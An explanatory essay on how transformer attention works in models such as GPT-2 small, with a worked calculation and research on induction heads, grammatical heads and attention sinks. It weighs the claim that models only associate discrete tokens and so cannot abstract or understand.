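# Whether language models read by associating categories through attention, and what that implies about their understanding

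## How a transformer turns text into predictions

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The best-known part of the design is attention, a calculation that uses information from earlier words to process a later one. People often describe attention as linking words or categories of words. Some conclude that a transformer can only associate the discrete pieces it receives, and so cannot abstract from them or understand them.

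That conclusion depends on an account of how transformers work that fits the smallest ones quite well but starts to fail once a model has more than one layer. The reasons only become clear when one goes through the calculation.

GPT-2 small is a convenient example. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and its weights (the numbers set during training) are public, so researchers have studied its insides for years. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four sizes, from GPT-2 small with 12 layers to the version now known as GPT-2 XL with 48. All four are weak by present standards, but *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of language models, still describes this type of transformer as the predominant one among leading models.

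### From text to vectors

Before GPT-2 does any arithmetic on an unfinished sentence such as "The cat sat on the", a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed list. GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries. Radford and colleagues built it with byte pair encoding, which starts from 256 single bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The example sentence has five tokens, one for each word.

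The same word can be split into different tokens depending on whether a space comes before it, because that space is usually part of the word's token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph.

The model uses each token's number in the list to look up a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token from then on. In GPT-2 small, an embedding has 768 numbers. Training sets them, and no programmer assigned a meaning to any of them. The model then adds a second vector of the same length that depends only on the token's position in the text, because attention by itself compares vectors without regard to their order. GPT-2 has 1,024 position vectors, one for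 each place in the longest text it can take. Most newer models instead use rotary embeddings, which, as Zhang and colleagues explain, encode position inside the attention calculation.

Many vectors lie between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog", although no token lies halfway between the two words, and every later step of the model adds, scales and blends vectors. A finite list of tokens and a limit of 1,024 positions allow only finitely many inputs, and hence finitely many internal states, but the number of possible full-length inputs has more than 4,800 digits. We can therefore infer very little about what a model can represent internally from the fact that text arrives in pieces.

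### Attention by hand

In each layer of GPT-2 small, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) step transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention step consists of 12 attention heads that work in parallel. Researchers usually count layers and heads from zero, so L1H5 means head 5 in layer 1, which is the second layer.

A head starts by computing three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It gets each of them by multiplying the position's vector by a matrix that training has set. In GPT-2 small these shorter vectors have 64 numbers each. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V, Vaswani and colleagues' formula for the head's result is

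Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A dot product is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The softmax function raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns any row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights.

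The calculation is small enough to do by hand for three tokens and vectors of length two. This example uses invented numbers to show what a head does at "sat" in "The cat sat". The query at "sat" is (1, 2), and the keys and values are as follows.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.088 | (1, 1) |
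| cat | (0, 2) | 4 | 2.828 | 16.919 | 0.734 | (4, 0) |
| sat | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.178 | (0, 2) |

The exponentials add up to 23.060, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The head then mixes the values in those proportions:

0.088 × (1, 1) + 0.734 × (4, 0) + 0.178 × (0, 2) = (3.02, 0.44)

Researchers would say that "sat" attends to "cat", or that the head looks at "cat". Both phrases are shorthand for the weight of 0.734 on "cat". A head need not put all its weight on one token, and the mixture here, (3.02, 0.44), does not equal the value of any of the three tokens.

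The other positions go through the same steps, except that GPT-2 masks out the positions after each one. If the model could use the next word while predicting it, it would have nothing to learn. "The" can therefore attend only to itself, with weight 1, and "cat" divides its weight between "The" and itself.

Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries produce larger scores. Large scores push softmax towards giving all the weight to one token, which leaves almost no training signal. In the example, the weight on "cat" would rise from 0.734 to 0.844 without the division. GPT-2 small's vectors have 64 entries, so the divisor is 8.

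A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, while its values and output matrix determine what it copies from them. The output matrix turns the short mixture of values back into a vector of 768 numbers. Elhage and colleagues showed that these two operations are completely separable mathematically, and named them the QK circuit and the OV circuit after the matrices involved.

Because of this separation, an attention map does not show what a head moves. If the value of "cat" in the example changes from (4, 0) to (−4, 0) and nothing else changes, the weights and any map of them stay the same, but the head's result becomes (−2.85, 0.44), nearly the reverse of what it was. A weight can also be high when the head moves almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often put their weight on a default token when they find no match, and the value vector at that token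 tends to be small. They therefore prefer to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector before drawing the map.

### What the layers add up to

The head's result does not replace the vector at "sat". The model adds it on. This running vector, which starts as the embedding plus the position vector and collects the output of every head and MLP layer, is the residual stream. Every position has its own. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer normalization, that comes before each part, one layer does the following to the vector x at a position:

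x′ = x + (the sum of the 12 heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Layer 1 then starts from x″. Because every part adds to the stream, later layers can use what earlier ones added, even many layers back. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel. Different parts can use different directions within the 768 dimensions, so one vector can hold several pieces of information without much interference.

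In layer 0, the queries, keys and values come straight from the embeddings and positions, so a weight between "sat" and "cat" relates those two tokens in their places. By layer 1, the vector at "sat" also includes information that layer 0 copied from "The" and "cat", and the vector at "on" includes information from all the words before it, so a weight between these vectors no longer relates just two tokens. Attention maps still label their rows and columns with the input words, but in layer 8 a label is a reliable guide to a vector's position and a much less reliable guide to its contents. Elhage and colleagues avoid the word "embedding" for these later vectors because the residual stream at one position often uses part of its space to store information about tokens at other positions.

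The MLP layers process each position separately, without attention. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer uses the 768 numbers at a position to compute 3,072 new ones (the width that the training company MosaicML lists for a GPT-2 of this size). It then applies a function that brings most negative values close to zero, and converts the result back into 768 numbers to add to the stream. Each of the 3,072 units in the middle is called a neuron. When the incoming vector has a certain pattern, the neuron responds strongly and adds its own fixed vector to the stream. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers often compare this to a memory, in which the layer's first matrix detects a pattern and its second supplies the matching content.

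The MLP layers hold roughly 57 million of the model's 124 million parameters. In each of the 12 layers, the two MLP matrices have 2 × 768 × 3,072 weights, about 4.7 million, and the attention matrices have 4 × 768 × 768, about 2.4 million. The attention matrices total roughly 28 million weights across all layers, and most of the remaining parameters are in the embedding table. Elhage and colleagues put the MLP share of a standard transformer's parameters at two-thirds, which matches these figures if the embedding table is excluded.

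They also call their neglect of MLP layers a major weakness. They concentrated on attention because they made progress on it sooner. The popular picture of transformers probably emphasizes attention for a similar reason, since attention weights, which can be drawn as lines between words, are much easier to illustrate than a sum over 3,072 neurons.

After layer 11, GPT-2 takes the vector at the last position, here the second "the", and computes its dot product with the embedding of every token in the list. (The model uses the same embedding table for input and output, according to zeromodels' *Run GPT-2 with Keras 3*.) Softmax turns the resulting 50,257 scores, called logits, into probabilities. A noun for something a cat might sit on should get a much higher probability than "although". *Transformer Explainer* (2026) presents a tool that runs GPT-2 in a web browser, where anyone can enter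 the sentence and see the actual figures. To write a longer text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

### How heads in successive layers combine

Elhage and colleagues worked out how much of this amounts to association in toy transformers that have attention but no MLP layers, adding one layer at a time.

With no layers, the model can use only the current token to predict the next. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

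One layer of attention adds patterns over three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams: an earlier token, the current token and a likely next one. If "keep" appeared earlier, "mind" becomes more likely after "in", and "bay" becomes more likely after "at". A one-layer model of this kind is in effect a huge table of such triples, so it is correct to describe it as a machine that associates tokens. One can read its behaviour off the large entries. It also makes the mistakes one would expect of such a table. When a single head handles both phrases, its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head cannot match each preposition to its noun, so it also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

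The standard example of what a second layer makes possible is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with "waxwing", the name of a bird. The paper splits the word into three tokens, but two, "wax" and "wing", are enough to show the mechanism. If the text runs "wax wing … wax", the model should predict "wing" next.

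The initial vector at "wing" doesn't record that "wax" came just before it, so comparing the second "wax" with "wing" would find nothing in common. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning (2025)* gives this as the reason the task takes two layers of attention. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

The first of the two heads attends from every position to the one just before it. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) identified a head like this in GPT-2 small, L4H11, from its attention pattern. At "wing", such a head copies information about "wax" into the residual stream. The vector at "wing" then encodes both "wing" and, in a different set of directions, the preceding token, "wax". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls that set of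 directions the previous-token subspace.

The induction head sits in a later layer. Its query at the second "wax" represents the current token, "wax". Its keys reflect the part of each earlier vector that records the preceding token, so the key at "wing" also represents "wax". Because the query and key match, their dot product is large, and softmax gives "wing" most of the weight. The values carry each token's own identity, so the head copies "wing" and raises its logit. The QK circuit thus uses the 'preceding token' part of the vector at "wing", while the OV circuit uses the part that identifies "wing" itself.

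An attention map would show this only as a line from "wax" to "wing". The line comes from a rule that applies to any two tokens, whatever their categories, and not from a learned association between words that often occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested their model on a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, although the statistics of English could not help there. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to define an induction head. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that following token's logit.

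This is more than association, but it is a modest kind of generality. Abstraction in a stronger sense would require an internal state that stays the same across different words with a shared role or relation, and that affects the output. An induction head performs the same operation on different tokens, but its vectors change with them. The key at "wing" encodes "wax" in particular, and with another pair of tokens it would encode something else. Other heads may go further. Feucht and colleagues found some that copy whole words made of several tokens, and Olsson and colleagues saw hints that certain induction heads also complete patterns whose parts resemble each other only more abstractly.

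Real induction circuits are somewhat more complicated than the two-step account. In a later correction to the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Chris Olah, one of its authors, reported that two of the induction heads in their model also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic arrangement is still common, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports induction heads broadly across transformer language models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026) still described them as a central copying mechanism. It counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, the head gave an average weight above 0.3 to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 such heads on sequences of 128 tokens. Models with an added component for copying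 had only 4 and copied better, so induction heads are one solution that training produces, and a different design can replace much of what they do.

### Telling causes from traces

Attention weights record what a head did on a given text. They cannot show by themselves whether the output depended on what the head did, so researchers use other methods to test that.

Ablation removes the output of part of a model, or replaces it with an average, to see what the model can no longer do. Feucht and colleagues ranked the attention heads of Meta's Llama-2-7b model by how much each helps copy single tokens. They then replaced the top heads' outputs with their averages over 1,024 random documents. The model could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still copy lists of English words.

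Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. In the waxwing case, the first run would use the full text "wax wing … wax", and the second would replace "wax wing" with unrelated tokens. The second text gives the model no basis for predicting "wing". If a researcher copies the output of a single head at the last position of the first run into the same place in the second, and the probability of "wing" rises, that head was carrying the relevant information. Feucht and colleagues scored every head in four models with a version of this procedure.

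In probing, a researcher trains a small, separate classifier to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from the model's internal vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain information about that property.

Of these methods, ablation and activation patching can show cause, because they change something inside the model and measure the effect. Probing cannot show cause, because a vector may contain information that no later layer uses. But ablation may make a head seem unnecessary only because another head does the same job, and a patching result is shown only for the kind of text the researcher tested.

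Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads account for most of in-context learning, by which they meant that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They examined 34 transformers over the course of training and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. They considered their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but correlational for large models with MLP layers. The heads form during the same short period early in training when predictions late in a text suddenly improve, and some other change in that period could cause both.

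## How attention is described, and what is inferred from it

Most people learn about attention from a short description in words rather than from the calculation, and their conclusions about the model depend partly on what the description leaves out.

*Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (Floridi and Nobre, 2024) quotes Wikipedia's definition of attention as a mechanism that calculates "soft" weights for each word, or more precisely for its embedding, in the context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once). "Soft" is accurate because the weights are graded, and "embedding" is more precise than "word", though it is correct only for the first layer. The definition omits that an attention head uses the weights to mix value vectors.

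A popular post by jamescosullivan, *transformers for dummies*, says the purpose of attention is to work out a word's meaning by measuring how closely the word is related to every other word in the sentence. A word's vector does pick up information from its context, but "closely related" is misleading. In the previous section's worked example, "sat" gave a weight of 0.734 to "cat" and only 0.178 to itself, although no word is more closely related to "sat" than "sat" itself.

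Longer accounts for non-specialists do better. Antikythera's *Transformers*, a book chapter by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, explains queries, keys, values, position and the MLP. It also explains that repeating the layers matters because later rounds of attention can combine phrases and concepts that earlier rounds built. Its main simplification is that softmax gives the best-matching key a weight near 1 and the others weights near 0, which makes a head seem to pick just one word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, avoid that mistake by describing a weighted combination of information from all other tokens, which refines each token's vector layer by layer. They don't mention the MLP layers or position, and "all others" is too broad for GPT-2, which masks out later tokens.

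The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer describes the whole design, but its abstract has probably misled people. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in the abstract that the design is "based solely on attention mechanisms" to contrast it with earlier translation models, which relied on recurrence (processing one word at a time and carrying a summary forward) or convolution (combining neighbouring words). Each layer of their model also contains a feed-forward network, their name for the MLP. In the part that processes the source sentence, this network has twice as many weights as the attention step, the same ratio as in GPT-2.

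Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head as reading information from the residual stream at one position and writing it at another. This description doesn't involve meaning or relevance, which makes it a safer starting point for experiments. The table compares the passages in which each source introduces the mechanism.

| Description | Value vectors | Position | MLP layers | Several layers |
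|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's definition | No | No | No | No |
| Antikythera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Millière and Buckner | Yes, as "information" | No | No | Yes |
| Vaswani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elhage and colleagues | Yes | Briefly | Deliberately set aside | Yes, up to two |

### What the words suggest

*Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026) opens with a complaint that "query", "key" and "head" have no basis in linguistics or statistics. Readers who meet these terms will at least look for a definition. "Attention" is more likely to mislead, because readers already know what it means for a person.

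Floridi and Nobre describe attention in cognitive science as the processes that prioritise signals relevant to guiding behaviour in the current situation. They consider its resemblance to attention in machine learning superficial and negligible. *Survey on Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2023) takes the resemblance more seriously, presenting attention in transformers as the AI version of the brain's ability to select. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024) likewise calls both kinds of attention selective, since a higher score for one part of the input leaves less for the rest. The Antikythera chapter leaves the matter open because psychological theories rarely define attention mathematically.

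The fixed total of a head's attention weights is a real similarity to human attention, though it also means that a head with no matching token must still put its weight somewhere, often on a default token. Other parts of the human case don't carry over. Levine's *paradigms of attention* cites the invisible gorilla experiment, in which most people who were counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking across the court. A model can still use a token that one of its heads nearly ignores. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with its own weights, so another head may give that token most of its weight. The MLP layers also process the vector at that token's position whatever the heads do. And the viewers knew what they were looking for, whereas a head's weights follow from the vectors and matrices.

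The word "importance" leads to a different mistake, because a high attention weight can reflect a word's position rather than its effect on meaning. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a technical monograph, describes the weights as reflecting the "relevance or importance" of each position to the current computation. Elhage and colleagues found heads that strongly prefer certain relative positions, including one that attends to either the current token or the one before it. A head that always attends one place back gives as much weight to "the" as to "not", though "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

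The *Survey on Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* uses "associate" to describe what attention does with "it" and "animal" in the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired," an example from Jay Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer*. In everyday use, an association is a lasting link that usually works in both directions. An attention weight exists only for the current text and works in one direction. A model's lasting links are in its trained matrices, as with the skip-trigrams of the one-layer models.

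The direction of attention affects when a model can use a clue. Millière and Buckner illustrate attention with "The student chose the class because it was easy", where "it" refers to "class". The word "easy" settles this, but GPT-2 cannot attend to later words, so its vector at "it" cannot contain anything from "easy". The model can use that clue only from "easy" onwards. Alammar's illustration shows a head linking "it" forward to "tired", which is possible in the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence, because every position there can attend to every other.

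Millière and Buckner write that attention heads can specialise in relationships such as subject–verb agreement. That is a fair summary of what a head contributes to, but "relationship" suggests that the head represents what connects two words. An attention weight is a single number, which doesn't identify the type of relation. Their example of agreement, "The keys to the cabinet", shows how misleading an attention map can be. GPT-2 has to predict "are" or "is" at "cabinet", before the text contains a verb. A head that helps by retrieving whether the subject is singular or plural would attend from "cabinet" to "keys", so the map would show a line between two nouns.

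### Four claims inside one

The sceptical conclusion about transformers combines four claims:

1. The reading claim: the model reads by attention.
2. The category claim: attention links categories.
3. The discreteness claim: the units are discrete, so the model cannot represent anything beyond them.
4. The understanding claim: therefore the model does not understand.

People who accept one of these often reject another, and they have different reasons.

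Vaswani and colleagues come close to the claim that language models read by associating categories through attention. They argued that attention can replace recurrence because it connects any two positions in a constant number of steps. In a recurrent network, that number grows with the length of the text, which makes links between distant words harder to learn. In a transformer of the GPT-2 type, attention is the only way for information to get from one position to another, but this doesn't show that attention also does most of the processing of that information.

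To test the reading claim for a particular task, a researcher could record the attention weights on a text, then run the model again with those weights fixed and the MLP layers ablated. Elhage and colleagues use a similar freezing of the weights as a thought experiment, to separate where heads attend from what they copy. If the model still does the task, attention accounts for most of it. If it fails, the MLP layers may have been contributing something essential, but removing them all at once could also break the model because later components would receive vectors unlike any in training. Finding that one MLP layer adds specific information that the task needs and no head supplied would be better evidence against the claim.

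The category claim has partial support. Millière and Buckner's example of agreement involves grammatical categories, and Vaswani and colleagues thought that many of their model's attention heads behaved in ways related to sentence structure and meaning. But neither source claims that attention in general links categories. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied, meaning that when a head attended to a token, it made the model more likely to predict that same token next. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copied some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is closer to the category claim.

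A head supports the category claim if its attention weights stay similar when a word is replaced by another from the same category, but change when the replacement comes from a different category. If it attends to "cat" in some sentence, it should also attend to "dog" or "teapot" in the same place, but not to "quickly". Ablating the head should also damage something the model does with that category. It would count against the claim if the weights followed relative position, depended on particular words, or matched any repeated token, as an induction head's do even on random sequences. Position needs the most care because English adjectives usually come just before nouns, so a head that always attends to the preceding token will often attend from nouns to adjectives without responding to either category.

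The sceptical argument also needs both the category claim and the discreteness claim, which are hard to reconcile. The tokenizer gives the model an entry number for "cat", and nothing in that number marks the word as a noun. A head that responds to nouns as a category must rely on something that the vectors for many different nouns share. If that shared state affects the output, it is an abstraction in the sense defined earlier. A sceptic could reply that the category is only a cluster of similar embeddings, which training produced because the words occur in similar places. That may explain where the category came from, but the model would still be using a property that isn't specific to any one token.

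None of these writers argues for the discreteness claim outright. Durt comes closest in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, where he holds that a language model has only the numerical relations within "co-text", his term for the text around a word. But he accepts that training abstracts general patterns from particular texts, which the discreteness claim rules out. Millière and Buckner report a related view, that models succeed by interpolating between memorised examples and fail on cases unlike their training data. That worry is about what the training data cover, and would apply equally to a system with continuous inputs. The Antikythera chapter even counts discrete symbols as an advantage of language, because speakers can combine them to express new concepts.

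In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) directly tested the literal version of the claim, that a model can process only what some token stands for. They gave models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families inputs that no text could produce. In one experiment, they replaced a word's embedding with a point on the line between "apples" and "bananas". Llama 3 treated every point as a fruit. When they asked whether the fruit was red, the answer shifted smoothly from yes to no as the point moved from "apples" to "bananas". For some of the models, the most common colour of the in-between fruit was green.

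In another experiment, they gave each token a "duration", which multiplies the token's exponential before softmax divides by the total. Halving the duration of "cat" in the worked example would lower its weight from 0.734 to 0.579. They gave Llama 3 a sentence consisting of the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they shortened the durations of the four tokens, the model's answer fell from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. A discrete reading predicts one answer per task. Across 200 counting tasks, they found 190% more distinct answers than that, or nearly three per task.

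These results rule out the literal version, but they are weaker evidence of abstraction than they look. Any smooth function gives some output for an input between two others. Marro and colleagues interpret "green" as knowledge of a fruit between apples and bananas, but both fruits can be green, so the blend may have weakened "red" and "yellow" and left the colour they share. The counting result also follows partly from the formula because, position aside, four identical tokens at half duration contribute as much to the first layer's mixture as two at full duration.

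The stronger claim, that a model has no abstractions, needs a different test. It would gain support if every internal state that affects the output were specific to particular tokens, so that a state taken from a sentence about cats was useless in one about teapots. It would lose support if a researcher could copy a state between texts with different words and the output changed according to the role or relation they share, without the original word reappearing. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment by Lasri and colleagues that offers partial evidence against the claim. Erasing information about grammatical number from a model's internal vectors impaired its subject–verb agreement, so the model was using number, a property that many nouns share. Copying the state between different nouns would show more directly that it is the same state each time.

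Durt does hold the understanding claim, but for a different reason. He argues that people can learn new words from text only because they already understand a wider context of shared situations and behaviour, which begins before a baby knows any words, whereas a model has only the text. This argument would apply to any system trained on text alone, with or without attention. He also explicitly denies that models merely parrot language. The idea of association settles little by itself, since the Antikythera chapter describes meaning as a web of associations, for people as well as models, and concludes that models can understand.

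Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because training rewards it for predicting the next token. Inferring directly that a model only associates because it uses attention is much the same mistake, except that it starts from part of the model's mechanism rather than its training objective.

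## Grammar in the attention maps of GPT-2 small

If attention heads link categories of words, their weights should follow those categories across many sentences. To look for this pattern, Vig and Belinkov (2019) ran GPT-2 small on thousands of ordinary sentences and added up the weights of each of its 144 heads by part of speech and by grammatical relation. They found a good deal of structure, but the head that seemed to follow grammar most closely turned out not to depend on it at all.

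### Counting attention by part of speech

Vig and Belinkov used 100,000 sentences from 10,000 articles in English Wikipedia, which OpenAI had excluded from GPT-2's training data. They used 10,000 of the sentences for the measurements and searched the full set for examples. The language-processing program spaCy labelled each word's part of speech and the grammatical relations between words.

On average, 57% of all attention went to the first token of the sentence, and in some heads the figure was over 97%. Vig and Belinkov considered the first token a default target and excluded attention to it, which they called null attention, so their other figures describe only the remaining attention.

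The first measure was the share of a head's remaining attention that goes to each part of speech. In L9H0, nouns received 43% of this attention, compared with a mean of 21% across all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave that part of speech more than double the mean share. These preferences also varied by layer. The five heads that most favoured determiners (words such as "the" and "a") were all in the first four layers, and the five that most favoured proper nouns were all in the last three.

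Position alone cannot easily explain these shares. A head that always attends one place back gives nouns roughly the share of tokens that are nouns, because each token is one place back from the next. L9H0 must therefore respond to something that nouns have more often than other words do, but this need not be their category. Most nouns are much rarer than words like "of" and more informative about the topic, so a head that favoured rare or topical words would also favour nouns.

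A large share can also amount to very little attention. If a head gives 95% of its weight to the first token and half of the rest to nouns, its noun share by this measure is 50%, although nouns receive only 2.5% of its weight.

### The head that aligned best with grammar

The second measure used dependency relations, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The cat sat on the mat", "cat" depends on "sat" as its subject, "on" depends on "sat", "mat" depends on "on", and each "the" depends on its noun. Vig and Belinkov scored every head by how much of its attention connects such pairs, in either direction:

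dependency alignment = (attention between grammatically related tokens) ÷ (all attention)

They report that alignment is strongest in the middle layers, specifically layers 2 to 4 in a model with layers numbered 0 to 11. The highest-scoring head was L4H11, at 0.42.

A third measure, variability, compares a head's weights in each sentence with its average weights for the same positions. A head with the same pattern in every sentence scores 0, and the maximum is 1. L4H11 scored 0.004, the lowest of all 144 heads, so its attention to the preceding token hardly depends on which words are in the sentence.

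L4H11's alignment is high because related words are often adjacent. In "The cat sat on the mat", a head that always attends one token back attends from "sat" to "cat", from "on" to "sat", from the second "the" to "on", and from "mat" to "the". (The score excludes its attention from "cat" to the first token, which counts as null attention.) Three of these four pairs are dependency relations, so the head scores 0.75 on this sentence without using any grammar. In the Wikipedia sentences, two adjacent tokens had a 42% chance of being related, so such a head should score about 0.42, and L4H11 scored 0.42.

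Vig and Belinkov had expected heads that depend on position to align poorly with grammar. Two such heads in layer 0 did, scoring 0.04 and 0.10, but one attends mostly to the current token, which cannot have a grammatical relation to itself, and the other spreads its attention over all earlier tokens.

Distance may also explain much of the peak in layers 2 to 4. The chance of a dependency relation falls from 42% for adjacent tokens to 7% for tokens five apart and 2% for tokens ten apart. Attention spans the shortest distances in layers 2 to 4, and across all heads, distance and alignment had a correlation of −0.73.

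L4H11 may still help GPT-2 with grammar by passing information about each word to the next, as previous-token heads do for induction. But its map would show a line between any two neighbouring words, so the line from "sat" to "cat" is not evidence that the head links verbs to their subjects.

### Specialist heads in BERT

A fairer test of a grammatical head is whether it does better than a rule that ignores the words. Two 2019 studies ran this test on BERT, a Google transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. In BERT, unlike in GPT-2, each position can attend to later words as well as earlier ones.

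*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) treats the word that a head weights most as the head's prediction of a given word's grammatical partner. It compares the best head for each relation with the best fixed rule, such as "choose the word two places to the left". *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) applies much the same method to a larger BERT with 384 heads and to a related model, RoBERTa. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The two studies used different texts and scoring rules, so each head is best compared with the fixed rule from its own study.

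| Relation | Clark and colleagues: best head | Fixed rule | Htut and colleagues: best head (BERT) | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Noun and determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Noun and adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |

The results for objects and determiners are far too good to come from a fixed positional rule. They also don't come from picking the best of many heads, because the best head for direct objects in a BERT with random weights reached only 12.9%. The advantage over the fixed rule is small for adjectives, and there is almost none for nouns that modify other nouns, as in "stock market", where Clark and colleagues' best head got 70.4% and the rule got 70.2%.

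GPT-2 could not have all of these heads in the same form, because its words cannot attend to later words. In Clark and colleagues' determiner head, "the" attends to its noun, which comes later in English. In their direct-object head, the object attends to its verb, which usually comes earlier, so GPT-2 could do the same.

Neither study found a head that handles grammar in general. Across all grammatical relations, Clark and colleagues' best head was right 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always chooses the next word. Htut and colleagues built complete dependency trees from the weights of single heads, but these were hardly better than a tree that attaches each word to its neighbour. When Clark and colleagues trained a classifier on the weights of all the heads, along with standard word vectors, it found the right partner for 77% of words. Much of the grammatical information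 in the weights is therefore spread over many heads. Htut and colleagues concluded that attention weights may not reveal much of the grammar that other methods find in these models. So if a single map shows no grammatical pattern, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the grammar.

### Why the first token gets so much attention

BERT has its own version of null attention. In layers 6 to 10, over half of its attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found that in their direct-object head, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also estimated that, from layer 5 on, slightly changing the attention weights on the separator would barely change BERT's output. They concluded that a head probably attends to the separator when its function does not apply.

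Researchers now call a token that collects attention in this way an attention sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) worked out how the sink arises in GPT-2 small. They used 300 texts (film reviews, maths problems and code), each cut to 40 tokens. They changed one part of the model at a time and measured the average attention weight that positions in the second half of the text placed on the first token. They left out the first three layers and the last, where sinks are weaker.

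| Change to the model | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the first token's embedding, keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Skip the MLP layers | 0.283 |

The most prominent feature of GPT-2 small's attention maps is heavy attention to the first token, which depends almost entirely on the token's position rather than on which word it is. Part of the cause is the first layer's MLP, which turns the vector for the first position into one with three extremely large entries. Later heads compute keys from that vector. GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to each head's queries, and in most heads it points in much the same direction as the first token's key. The first token therefore gets a high score from every position in those heads, whatever the text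 is about.

Sinks also form in transformers without a query bias, without MLP layers or without position vectors, so training must be able to produce them in several ways. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in newer models, where early MLP layers give a few tokens' vectors extremely large entries and some heads' queries match the resulting keys.

Ran-Milo and colleagues leave open why models develop sinks at all. Part of the answer is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head cannot switch off. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that this makes a sink unavoidable for one simple task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. If a single attention layer spread its weight over ordinary tokens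 at those other positions, its value matrix would have to map those tokens to nearly zero, and the layer could not then output their average at the trigger. So when it should output zero, it must put nearly all its weight on a first token whose value is close to zero. With several layers, the proof guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. A model can do the task without a sink if it replaces softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to 1.

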